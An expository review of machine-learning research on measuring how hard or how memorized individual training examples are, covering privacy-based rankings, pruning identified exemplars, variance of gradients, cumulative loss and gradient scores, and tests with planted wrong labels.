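$$\text{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k f_{\theta_i}(x)_k$$

These two measures are the most highly correlated of the five, but they can differ. Suppose three models classify three images, and the only labels are "chair" and "not a chair".

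| Image | Probability of "chair" from each model | Average disagreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic chair | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Unusual chair | 0.90, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The models agree completely about the blurred photograph because none of them can identify it. Average confidence is fairly high for the unusual chair, even though one model predicts the other label, because the measure doesn't depend on which label each model predicts.

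The paper's main text describes ensembles of models with different numbers of parameters, trained on different subsets of the data. But according to the appendix, the models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 started from different random parameters. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 11 pretrained networks with different architectures, so that ensemble gives the clearest evidence of whether the same images are easy for different kinds of model.

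### The strongest privacy that leaves an example recognisable

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one training example hardly changes the probability of any outcome of training. No outcome can become more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen number, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

To meet this guarantee, the training procedure limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the training steps. The noise hides the effect of a single unusual image but not the combined effect of many similar ones. Carlini and colleagues train a series of models with different values of $\varepsilon$ and, for each image, find the smallest value at which a model classifies it correctly. To rule out lucky guesses, they also require 90% of the less private models to classify it correctly.

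This measure has a mathematical connection to the memorization score. Suppose that privately trained models classify an image correctly with probability $a$ when they train on it and $b$ when they don't. The guarantee implies that

$$a \leq e^{\varepsilon} b$$

The formula omits a small extra probability that practical versions allow. If $b$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 1, then $a$ can be at most 2.7%, so the model can hardly learn the image by memorizing it. When $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit is 148 times $b$, which is above 100% and so doesn't constrain $a$. An image that models get right at a small $\varepsilon$ must therefore have support from other images. An image that they get wrong may still have such support, because the noise can also hide a pattern that a small group of images share and that an ordinary model would learn easily.

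The privacy measure is the only one of the five that uses the label in the dataset. The others compare a model's outputs with each other, or look at its confidence in whatever label it predicts. If someone labels an ordinary chair "not a chair" and the models don't learn that label, they may all confidently predict "chair". The image then looks well represented on the other measures but is an outlier on the privacy measure.

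### What disagreement between the measures can identify

The measures give similar rankings for most images, and Carlini and colleagues found that people's choices of good and bad examples broadly matched these rankings. To find images on which the measures disagree, they combined four of the five into two groups, called "boundary" and "ensemble". The paper lists the perturbation and fine-tuning measures for both groups, which must be a slip. The ensemble group is almost certainly agreement and confidence, since both come from an ensemble and they have the highest correlation of any pair.

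They define three sets of images by where the images rank:

| Set | Ensemble group | Boundary group | Privacy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized exceptions | Top 25% | Bottom 50% | Bottom 50% |
| Uncommon submodes | Top 50% | Top 50% | Bottom 25% |
| Canonical prototypes | Top | Top | Top |

Ordinary models are confident on a memorized exception, but the image is close to a boundary and private models do poorly on it. Besides the dress-like shirts, Carlini and colleagues found a large cluster of boot-like sneakers in Fashion-MNIST that look the same as a cluster of exceptions from the "ankle boot" class. In ImageNet, they show exceptions from both "laptop" and "notebook", and from both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A photograph of sunglasses barely indicates which label the dataset uses, so a model that is confident of the right one has probably memorized it. This is an inference from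 confidence, and confirming it would require retraining without the image.

Uncommon submodes, such as the serif 1s in MNIST, can indicate where more data would help. The rule could also catch mislabelled images like those described above, for which ordinary models confidently predict a label other than the wrong one they were given.

Canonical prototypes rank near the top on every measure. Requiring a high rank on all of them should exclude misleading images that rank highly on only one. Carlini and colleagues sorted the prototypes in the CIFAR-10 "airplane" class into visual clusters, so that a person can see several typical kinds of aeroplane instead of a single average one.

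Carlini and colleagues chose the thresholds, which don't mark natural divisions in the data. If the three rankings were unrelated, the rule for memorized exceptions would still select about 6% of images by chance (25% × 50% × 50%). The real rankings are correlated, so fewer images should meet the rule, but meeting it is weak evidence on its own that a model memorized an image. Rankings also differ by class. On the fine-tuning measure, Fashion-MNIST shirts cluster among the outliers, while trousers and sandals are common at the other end. A threshold for the whole dataset would therefore select many more shirts than one applied within each class.

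### Removing weights from a network

Weight pruning shrinks a network by setting some of its parameters to zero, whereas data pruning removes training examples. Networks often keep nearly the same accuracy after losing most of their weights, which raises the question of what the removed weights did. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the individual images on which pruned and unpruned networks differ.

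They used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and applied it gradually during training. The removed weights still received gradient updates, so a weight could return if it proved useful. For each level of pruning, from 30% to 90% of the weights, they trained 30 networks from random starting parameters. They also trained 30 unpruned networks for comparison. Training many networks reduces the risk of mistaking a chance difference between two runs for an effect of pruning.

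For each test image, they found the modal label, which is the label that the largest number of networks in a population predict. If $y^M_{i,0}$ is the modal label of the unpruned networks for image $i$, and $y^M_{i,t}$ is the modal label after removing a fraction $t$ of the weights, then

$$\text{PIE}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y^M_{i,0} \neq y^M_{i,t} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

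An image with a value of 1 is a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE. For example, if 17 of 30 unpruned networks label a picture "canoe" and 13 label it "paddle", but the pruned networks split 14 to 16, the picture is a PIE. If the vote for "canoe" falls from 30 to 16, it is not a PIE, although pruning changed many more votes. The test doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

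### Which images change their label

Hooker and colleagues tested ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the networks sorted by whether the person was blond. They also tested quantization, which stores each weight with less numerical precision. On ImageNet they counted the PIEs, and the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy:

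| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% pruning, PIEs made up 10.27% of the test images in ImageNet, 2.16% in CIFAR-10 and 16.17% in CelebA. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points, so many of the changed labels must have been wrong both before and after pruning, or have changed from wrong to right. A few classes lost a lot of accuracy, while the gains in other classes were smaller on average.

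The smaller figures in the table need more caution. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly changes a network, and accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, yet 2,019 images still counted as PIEs, more than at 30% pruning. This is probably because about 2,000 images are so close to a tie between labels that two populations of 30 networks can easily have different modal labels. Comparing two separate populations of unpruned networks would measure this background rate. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 classes should pass by chance, so 58 or 68 is little evidence of an effect. The figures for 70% and 90% pruning are well above both background levels.

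PIEs are also hard for unpruned networks. One unpruned network had an accuracy of 76.75% on ImageNet overall, but only 39.81% on the PIEs from 90% pruning. Excluding those images raised its accuracy to 81.20%. On the PIEs from 30% pruning, its accuracy was only 26.21%, probably because light pruning changes only the least certain predictions, while heavier pruning also affects easier images.

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures without telling them which were PIEs. The volunteers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of PIEs and 8.90% of other images. They saw several objects in 59.15% of PIEs and 39.53% of other images. The largest difference was in pictures that require a choice between very similar classes, such as "bassinet" and "cradle". These pictures made up 43.55% of PIEs and 8.9% of other images. The paper's summary also describes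 PIEs as lower in quality, but the volunteers reported blur and other corruption about equally often in both groups (13.72% and 14.37%).

However, pruned networks were less accurate on images that researchers had deliberately corrupted. At 90% pruning, accuracy on images with impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, fell from 42.23% to 25.29%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks use much of their extra capacity for atypical images. Judging by the volunteers' answers, the explanation may be broader, since many PIEs contain common objects and are difficult only because more than one label fits. The networks also can't have memorized the PIEs' labels, because PIEs are test images that the networks never trained on. Pruning may instead weaken what the networks learned from similar training images.

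### What privacy noise and pruning each take away

Private training limits how much a model can learn from any one example or small group of examples, no matter how many parameters the model has. Pruning limits only the number of parameters, so a pruned network can still memorize a single picture if it has enough weights left. Strong privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that a model can't do this.

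Private training and pruning should therefore affect different images. Private models fail to learn the serif 1s because there are too few of them. Pruned networks may well still recognise them, since recognising a simple shape takes little capacity. Conversely, a picture of both a canoe and a paddle can become a PIE even if the dataset contains many such pictures. The cat mislabelled "chair" is an outlier on the privacy measure, because private models will hardly ever match its label, but it isn't a PIE if the pruned and unpruned networks all predict "cat".

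Rare images are probably at risk from both. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks store typical examples from majority groups across the whole network but rely on a small set of neurons for minority examples. If so, removing a few important weights could erase a rare pattern while leaving common ones almost intact.

### Whether compressed models still lose the same kinds of example

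In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the PIE test on text. They applied eight pruning methods to BERT, a pretrained transformer, and to the older BiLSTM, which processes text word by word in both directions. They removed between 20% and 99% of the parameters and again trained 30 networks for each setting. On a dataset of sentence pairs, removing 20% of BERT's parameters turned between 3% and 8% of test examples into PIEs, depending on the method. As with images, pruned and unpruned models were generally less accurate on PIEs. The PIEs were also concentrated among examples with a high EL2N score, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the label early in training.

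At the most extreme level of pruning, the test stops identifying difficult examples. With several pruning methods, 50% of film reviews became PIEs on a two-label task, and 66% of sentence pairs did on a three-label task. This is about what one would expect if the pruned networks gave every example the same label. PIEs tend to contain slightly more difficult language. For BERT on sentence pairs, they were at most about 3% harder to read on average, and about 2% longer.

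Tropeano and colleagues found PIEs in common and rare classes alike. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions, and found that performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer classes with all four pruning methods. Their X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, which is air in the space between the lungs. They suggest that networks learn common diseases in several redundant ways and have fewer ways to recognise rare ones. Their results are compatible with Tropeano and colleagues' because a PIE is any example whose modal label changes, while Khalid and colleagues measured how much performance fell in each class.

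The medical study is weaker evidence about which pruning method is best. The two methods that use gradients preserved performance better at high levels of pruning, but they removed weights before the networks trained on the medical images. The other two removed weights after that training, and the networks were not trained further to recover lost performance.

For language models, the evidence on rare facts conflicts. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the internal signals of four models to 4 bits and counted the questions that each model had answered correctly before but now got wrong. When only one model had answered a question correctly, that model was six to eight times as likely to get it wrong after rounding as when all four had answered correctly. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of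 fact, so rare facts may be vulnerable to any such disturbance, not just rounding. However, a correct answer from only one model may have been a lucky guess, which is easy to lose.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the opposite pattern. They tested three models with 11 methods of pruning and quantization, and grouped facts by the popularity of their subjects. After mild compression, every group kept a similar proportion of its original accuracy. Stronger compression tended to reduce accuracy by a larger proportion for facts about popular subjects, although the models still answered those questions best except when compression had ruined the model altogether.

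The two results may differ partly because Wu and colleagues compare total accuracy before and after compression, so new correct answers can offset lost ones. Suppose a model correctly answers questions about 100 rare facts and 450 popular ones. After compression, it loses 40 of the correct answers on rare facts but gains 25 others, leaving 85% of its original score. On popular facts, it loses 90 and gains 10, leaving 82%. Accuracy then falls proportionally more on popular facts, even though the model lost 40% of its original correct answers on rare facts and only 20% on popular ones.

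## Scores from a single training run

Jiang and colleagues needed 18,000 models to compute their CIFAR-10 scores, so they also looked for proxies. A proxy ranks examples in roughly the same order as the C-score without estimating its value. They first tried distances between pictures, then how quickly a single network learns each one.

### Distances between pictures

A generic chair has a high C-score because many similar pictures share its label. It might therefore be enough to measure how close each picture is to others with the same label, and how far it is from the rest. For a picture $x$ among $N$ training pictures, Jiang and colleagues compute

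$$\hat{C}^{\pm L}(x, y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, e^{-\|x_i - x\|^2 / h^2}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if picture $i$ has the same label as $x$ and −1 if it has a different one. The exponential is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant pictures, and $h$ sets how quickly it falls.

Scores based on distances between raw pixels had a rank correlation with the C-score of only 0.083 on CIFAR-10 and 0.105 on CIFAR-100. The best of the four distance measures tested was the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a picture's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. Its correlations were 0.103 and 0.151. Raw pixels are a poor basis for judging similarity, because two photographs of the same chair, one against a white wall and one against a black wall, differ in most of their pixels.

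Distances between the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer worked better, and using the labels helped again. The correlation persisted long after training had converged, so the network retains some information about how pictures relate to each other that it doesn't need for classifying them. But even these distances did not identify the large clusters of near-uniform pictures at the top of the C-score ranking, and the results depended heavily on the choice of distance.

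### Learning speed

To measure learning speed, Jiang and colleagues recorded the probability that a network gave to each picture's label, and averaged it from the start of training. If $p_t$ is the probability at epoch $t$, the cumulative confidence after $T$ epochs is

$$\bar{p}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Suppose the probability for one picture rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first epoch, and for another after the fifth. After ten epochs, both probabilities are 0.9, but their averages are 0.82 and 0.50. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between this average and the C-score reached about 0.9. The fraction of epochs with a correct prediction and the average of the highest probability for any label also correlated strongly with the C-score.

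It isn't obvious that learning speed should track the C-score. The C-score depends on how well finished models classify a picture they never trained on, while learning speed depends on how soon a model gets a picture right during training. A large network can fit even random labels, so it could in principle fit the iron throne as quickly as a generic chair. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a training step on one chair also helps with other chairs, which speeds up learning and lets a model recognise a chair it has never trained on.

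Their experiment with the thinned-out CIFAR-10 dataset supports this. With most of the regular pictures gone, the lowest-scoring group passed 30% accuracy around epoch 50, compared with less than 20% at the same point in the original run. This is probably because fewer other pictures were pulling the network towards different labels.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses learning speed as a proxy for the memorization score, measured as the training iteration from which a network classifies an example correctly until the end of the run. For 150 random CIFAR-100 examples, it reports that this proxy closely tracks Feldman and Zhang's estimates, which track scores from leaving out one example at a time. The sample is small, and each leave-one-out score came from only two networks, one trained with the example and one without, so chance differences between runs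 add noise.

### Two optimisers compared

Jiang and colleagues also used the C-score to compare two training procedures on CIFAR-10. One was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same learning rate for all parameters; they lowered this rate in stages. The other was Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. They grouped the training pictures by C-score and plotted each group's accuracy during training.

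Under SGD, the network learned the high-scoring groups first and hardly learned the lowest-scoring ones while the learning rate was high. Under Adam, the groups differed less and training converged sooner. Test accuracy was 95.14% with SGD and 92.97% with Adam. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SGD in effect imposes a curriculum, in which the network learns the strongest regularities first and can build better features on them.

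One comparison between SGD and Adam can't establish that the order of learning caused the difference in test accuracy, because the two optimisers also set the size of each step differently. The paper's appendix gives the learning rate schedule, momentum and weight decay for SGD but no settings for Adam, so some of the 2.17-point gap may be due to tuning. A better test would keep the optimiser fixed and change only the order, for instance by withholding the low-scoring pictures at first.

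### Forgetting, variability and depth

During training, a network can start to misclassify an example it previously classified correctly. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts how often this happens to each example. If $a_t$ is 1 when the network classifies an example correctly at step $t$ and 0 when it doesn't, a forgetting event occurs whenever $a_t = 1$ and $a_{t+1} = 0$. An example with the record 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 has two forgetting events.

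Testing every example after every step would take too long, so Toneva and colleagues test an example only when it comes up for training. This gives a lower bound on the number of forgetting events, because the network may forget an example and relearn it between tests. An example that the network never gets right has no forgetting events, even though it is among the hardest, so they rank it as if the network had forgotten it infinitely often.

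Across five runs, the network never forgot 91.7% of MNIST's training examples once it had learned them, compared with 31.3% of CIFAR-10's. To check how much forgetting is due to chance, Toneva and colleagues replaced the normal training steps with random ones of a similar size. These caused at most two forgetting events per example, and usually none.

Forgetting is related to learning speed but distinct from it. The rank correlation between the number of forgetting events and how long the network took to first get an example right was 0.56, so some examples are learned early and then lost. Jiang and colleagues found that forgetting correlated slightly less well with the C-score than their cumulative measures did, and took more epochs to reach its best correlation. They suspect this is because a network can't forget a hard example until it has learned it.

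In another experiment, Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had, and trained a network on each set in turn for 20 epochs. Accuracy on the unforgettable set fell only slightly while the network trained on the forgettable one, but accuracy on the forgettable set fell much more while it trained on the unforgettable one. Unforgettable examples seem to depend on patterns that also appear in the rest of the data, including harder examples.

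Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced for text datasets in 2020, computes two numbers for each example. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the correct label over the epochs, the same as Jiang and colleagues' cumulative confidence. Variability is the standard deviation of that probability. If the probability stays at 0.5 for one example and jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through training for another, both have a confidence of 0.5, but their variabilities are 0 and 0.4. On the resulting map, easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability.

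Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur proposed prediction depth in 2021. It is measured across the layers of a trained network instead of the epochs of a run. At each layer, a simple classifier labels the example by a vote among the training examples with the most similar outputs at that layer. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. Examples with a greater prediction depth are harder.

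### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, track which pixels a prediction depends on, and how much this changes during training. Their score, VoG, takes five steps:

1. Save $K$ checkpoints during training.
2. At each checkpoint $t$, take the network's raw score for the image's class, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Compute the gradient $S_{t,i}$ of that class score with respect to each pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels.
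3. For each pixel, compute the mean gradient over the checkpoints and the spread around it.
4. Average the spread over all $N$ pixels.
5. Subtract the average for the image's class and divide by the standard deviation for that class.

With the usual formula for a standard deviation, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} S_{t,i} \qquad \text{VoG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i} - \mu_i)^2}$$

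The equation in the paper has the square root over $1/K$ only. This may be a misprint, but it affects the ranking. Suppose that two images have two pixels each and that there are three checkpoints:

| Image | Gradients for pixel 1 | Gradients for pixel 2 | Score with the root over the whole sum | Score with the root over $1/K$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.22 | 5.20 |
| B | −2, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.63 | 4.62 |

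For the first pixel of image A, the mean is 0 and the squared deviations are 9, 0 and 9. Their average is 6, so the pixel's spread is the square root of 6, or 2.45. The second pixel never changes, so its spread is 0, and image A's average spread is 1.22. Both pixels of image B have a spread of 1.63, so B ranks as harder. If the square root covers only $1/K$, the deviations stay squared, which gives more weight to the large changes in image A's first pixel, and A ranks as harder. Anyone who computes VoG should therefore check which version the released code uses.

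If the class average is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.40, the final scores are 0.56 for A and 1.58 for B. This normalisation keeps a class with generally high scores from filling the top of the ranking. Two images from different classes can therefore have the same VoG even if one class is much harder. Before normalisation, classes with higher average scores tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CIFAR-100.

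A constant gradient, like that of the second pixel of image A, adds nothing to the score, however large it is. VoG could therefore be low for a hard image if the network settles early on the wrong answer and keeps relying on the same pixels.

VoG needs only one training run and doesn't require an ensemble or a nearest-neighbour classifier at each layer. Agarwal and colleagues saved 32 checkpoints on ImageNet but found that three gave a similar ranking. They report that rankings are stable between runs, and that VoG is higher on average for training examples with shuffled labels. VoG also works for unlabelled images, because the gradient can use the predicted class instead of the true one. The same gradient, taken once from a trained network, is a common kind of saliency map.

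Low-scoring images tend to show a centred object on a plain background, while high-scoring ones are more often cluttered, zoomed in, partly hidden or taken from an unusual angle. When Agarwal and colleagues divided the test images into ten groups by VoG, the error rate rose with the score on all three datasets, more steeply on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

### Why the ranking reverses during training

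The relationship between VoG and error rate depends on which epochs the checkpoints come from. Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG separately for the first three epochs and the last three. Images with high scores had the highest error rates when the scores came from late checkpoints, and the lowest when they came from early ones.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to easy examples driving the updates at the start of training. What the network learns then changes how it responds to those examples, so their gradients vary the most. Later, its responses to easy examples have stabilized, and hard examples drive the remaining changes. This explanation fits what is known about learning speed, but they did not test it separately. VoG measures changes in how a class score depends on the pixels, not how much each example contributes to an update.

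The reversal is also less general than the paper's main text suggests. According to the appendix, it appeared on the two CIFAR datasets only when Agarwal and colleagues lowered the learning rate for the early stage from 0.1 to 0.001. At the higher rate, the network may learn the easy examples too quickly for three epochs to capture the process. Still, a VoG score from early checkpoints can mean the opposite of one from late checkpoints, and in a score that combines both, the two effects may partly cancel out.

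### Images from outside the training distribution

If VoG is high for unfamiliar images, it might also detect inputs that don't belong to any class the network knows. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, where 50% is chance. On corrupted MNIST digits, VoG scored 85.42%, better than seven of the nine other methods. The two that scored higher, at 89.89% and 95.93%, require training an additional model.

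They also trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and compared VoG with a simple baseline, the network's highest class probability, on five sets of other images. VoG was better by 2.62 points on average. Its average lead was 6.2 points with a wide residual network and 3.0 with ResNet-18, but with DenseNet it was 1.4 points worse. It also did clearly worse than the baseline at detecting pure noise with two of the three networks.

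The weakest result is on ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them. Of these images, 30% fell in the top quarter of VoG scores and 24% in the bottom quarter, only slightly different from the 25% in each that a random ranking would give. An image that a network confidently mistakes for a known object may produce gradients as steady as those of a real example of that object, and so get a similar VoG score.

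### Adding up the loss

Most of these scores started as intuitions that later correlated with something more expensive. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, tried to prove a link to the memorization score. Their measure, cumulative sample loss, adds up an example's loss over the whole run:

$$\text{CSL}(x, y) = \sum_{t=0}^{T_{\max}-1} L\left(f_{\theta_t}(x), y\right)$$

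With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each term is $-\ln p_t$. Cumulative loss therefore uses the same probabilities as cumulative confidence but gives much more weight to very low ones. Over ten epochs, an example whose probability stays at 0.5 has a total loss of 6.9. An example at 0.01 for five epochs and 0.99 for the other five has the same average confidence but a total loss of 23.1.

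The proof has two steps, both about averages over a group of examples. The first shows that a group's average memorization can't be large if its average learning time is short. The second shows that its average learning time can't be long if its average cumulative loss is small. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mem}] \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{CSL}] + \beta - \xi}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $\xi$ is an offset that brings the sum into the right range. The stability constant $\beta$ is the most that leaving out one training example can change the loss on any example. The proof also assumes that the gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the weights, and that random batches give unbiased estimates of it. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so Ravikumar and colleagues adapt the result to it separately.

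The inequality rules out heavy average memorization in a group with a low cumulative loss, but a group with a high loss may not be memorized at all. For example, a badly blurred photograph that a network never fits has a high loss and a memorization score near zero. The inequality also doesn't rank individual examples. To test whether the bounds are close to the real values, Ravikumar and colleagues grouped examples into bins and plotted the averages for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The points lay almost on straight lines, which is good evidence that the bounds are close for groups.

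The stability assumption is harder to accept for a dataset with memorized examples. If removing the iron throne from the training set raises the loss on it from almost nothing to nearly $L_{\max}$, then $\beta$ must also be nearly $L_{\max}$, and the inequality allows almost any memorization score. Ravikumar and colleagues show that they can drop this assumption if models trained without the examples have, on average, no higher loss on them than untrained models. This condition is reasonable for a whole dataset but probably false for a group of mislabelled pictures, since trained models can predict their given labels less often than chance.

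The practical case for cumulative loss therefore rests mostly on measurement. Ravikumar and colleagues compared five proxies with Feldman and Zhang's published scores, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all examples | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorized | ImageNet, all examples | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
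| Input curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Input curvature measures how sharply the loss curves around an image, and loss sensitivity measures how much the loss responds to changes in the pixels. The loss at the end of training probably does badly on CIFAR-100 because the network has fitted nearly every example by then, so the losses vary little between examples.

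Cumulative loss has the highest correlation in every column, but its correlation is much lower among the most memorized examples. Some of that drop is inevitable, because their memorization scores are closer together. The paper also reports cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.79 for the full datasets, but these are harder to interpret because two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they are only weakly correlated. For the most memorized CIFAR-100 examples, loss sensitivity has a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a correlation of only 0.39.

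Training already computes the loss, so recording it takes almost no extra compute. Ravikumar and colleagues report that this uses four orders of magnitude less compute than Feldman and Zhang's method, and 14 times less than input curvature.

A high loss doesn't show which part of a picture was difficult. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* studies this with Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Networks learn the background first, so a common landbird on water can have a higher loss than a rare landbird on land, even though the rare bird is harder to recognise.

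The paper proves a version of this for a simplified model of network training. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of pictures whose background matches the label, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ the strengths of the background and of the bird as signals. If

$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then for some period at the start of training, every picture with a matching background has an expected loss below that of random guessing, and every other picture has one above it, whatever the bird looks like. When 95% of backgrounds match, this happens if the background signal is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. The theorem covers only this early period. The claim that the background also dominates the loss summed over a full run depends on a further argument and on experiments.

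### Adding up the gradient

At the ICLR conference in 2026, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, proposed a cheaper score. Cumulative sample gradient adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. Papernotes' *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a second-hand summary of the paper, gives the formula as

$$\text{CSG}(x, y) \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T_{\max}} \left\| \nabla_x L\left(f_{\theta_t}(x), y\right) \right\|_2^2$$

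This score adds up the size of the loss gradient, whereas VoG measures how much the gradient of a class score varies. A large gradient that never changes therefore adds its full size to this score but nothing to VoG.

Ravikumar and colleagues show that memorization puts an upper limit on the cumulative gradient, so a group with a very high score must contain memorized examples. The theory for cumulative loss works in the opposite direction. According to Papernotes, the proof for the cumulative gradient again assumes a bounded loss, smooth gradients and stability, and it also assumes that the network has no residual connection around its first layer. As with cumulative loss, the result concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular high-scoring picture is memorized.

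The score takes less compute because training can stop early. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the gradients rise, peak and then decline during training, and that the overall size of the network's weights peaks at the same time. Stopping at that peak makes the score up to 10 times faster to compute than cumulative loss and about 140 times faster than input curvature. Papernotes gives its correlation with the memorization scores as 0.72 on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on ImageNet, compared with 0.79 and 0.64 for cumulative loss. A variant that adds up the loss until the same stopping point reaches 0.77 and 0.62.

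Stopping early avoids most of the training for someone who wants only the scores. It doesn't help someone who also needs the fully trained network. According to the same summary, one network's accuracy was 63.1% at the stopping point, compared with 74.9% at the end of training. Someone who trains to the end anyway can record the cumulative loss with almost no extra computation.

### A score from one checkpoint

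A score that needs only a finished network would also work when nobody kept a record of training. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* returns to the idea of distances between examples, but measures them between the network's raw class scores and corrects for crowding. The similarity of two examples is $e^{-t\,d}$, where $d$ is their distance and $t$ sets the scale. Each example in a set $X$ gets a weight $w$, chosen so that the weighted similarities to any member of the set add up to 1. The magnitude potential of a point $z$ is then

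$$\rho(z, X) = \sum_{x \in X} e^{-t\,d(z, x)}\, w(x)$$

If two examples are nearly identical and a third is far away, the weights are about ½, ½ and 1. The pair counts as much as the single example, so a large cluster can't drown out a small one. The final score divides the potential from the example's own class by the potential from the whole dataset, leaving the example itself out of both:

$$R(z) = \frac{\rho(z, X_c \setminus \{z\})}{\rho(z, X \setminus \{z\})}$$

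A low ratio means the example's own class accounts for little of its surroundings, which suggests memorization. The paper proves that the potential changes smoothly as $z$ moves, and that at very large $t$ it depends only on the nearest neighbour. It also derives a way to leave out one example without recomputing all the weights. None of these results concerns memorization, so the evidence linking a low ratio to memorization is purely empirical.

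That evidence comes from one ResNet-50 that had reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training set. The Spearman correlation between the ratio and Feldman and Zhang's scores was −0.763 at the best scale, negative because a low ratio goes with high memorization. Simpler measures from the same checkpoint correlated less strongly, at 0.661 for the entropy of the predicted probabilities and 0.507 for the loss. These Spearman figures aren't comparable with the Pearson figures for cumulative loss. The method requires no retraining, but it involves inverting a matrix of similarities among 20,000 examples, and the best result averages over ten random samples of that size.

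The ratio is much less reliable for finding the most memorized examples. Its top 500 included only 88 of the 500 examples with the highest memorization scores, missing more than four-fifths of them. The top 500 from the simpler measures included 18 or 19, and a random 500 would include about 5. This is a strict test, because many CIFAR-100 examples probably have memorization scores so close to the maximum that small estimation errors determine which ones make the top 500.

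## Tests against wrong labels and human judgement

Nobody knows the true difficulty of a training example, so researchers can't check a difficulty score against it. A high correlation with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores shows only that the two scores agree. Some researchers instead plant wrong labels in a dataset and check whether a score ranks those examples among the hardest. Others compare a score with people's judgements of which pictures are good or bad examples of a class.

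### Planted labels and learning speed

Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained a network on the altered set. They then ranked the pictures by cumulative accuracy and by cumulative confidence, their two most promising proxies for the C-score. With either proxy, over 95% of the lowest-ranked quarter had random labels, compared with 25% for a random ranking. Forgetting events and the local outlier factor were not competitive.

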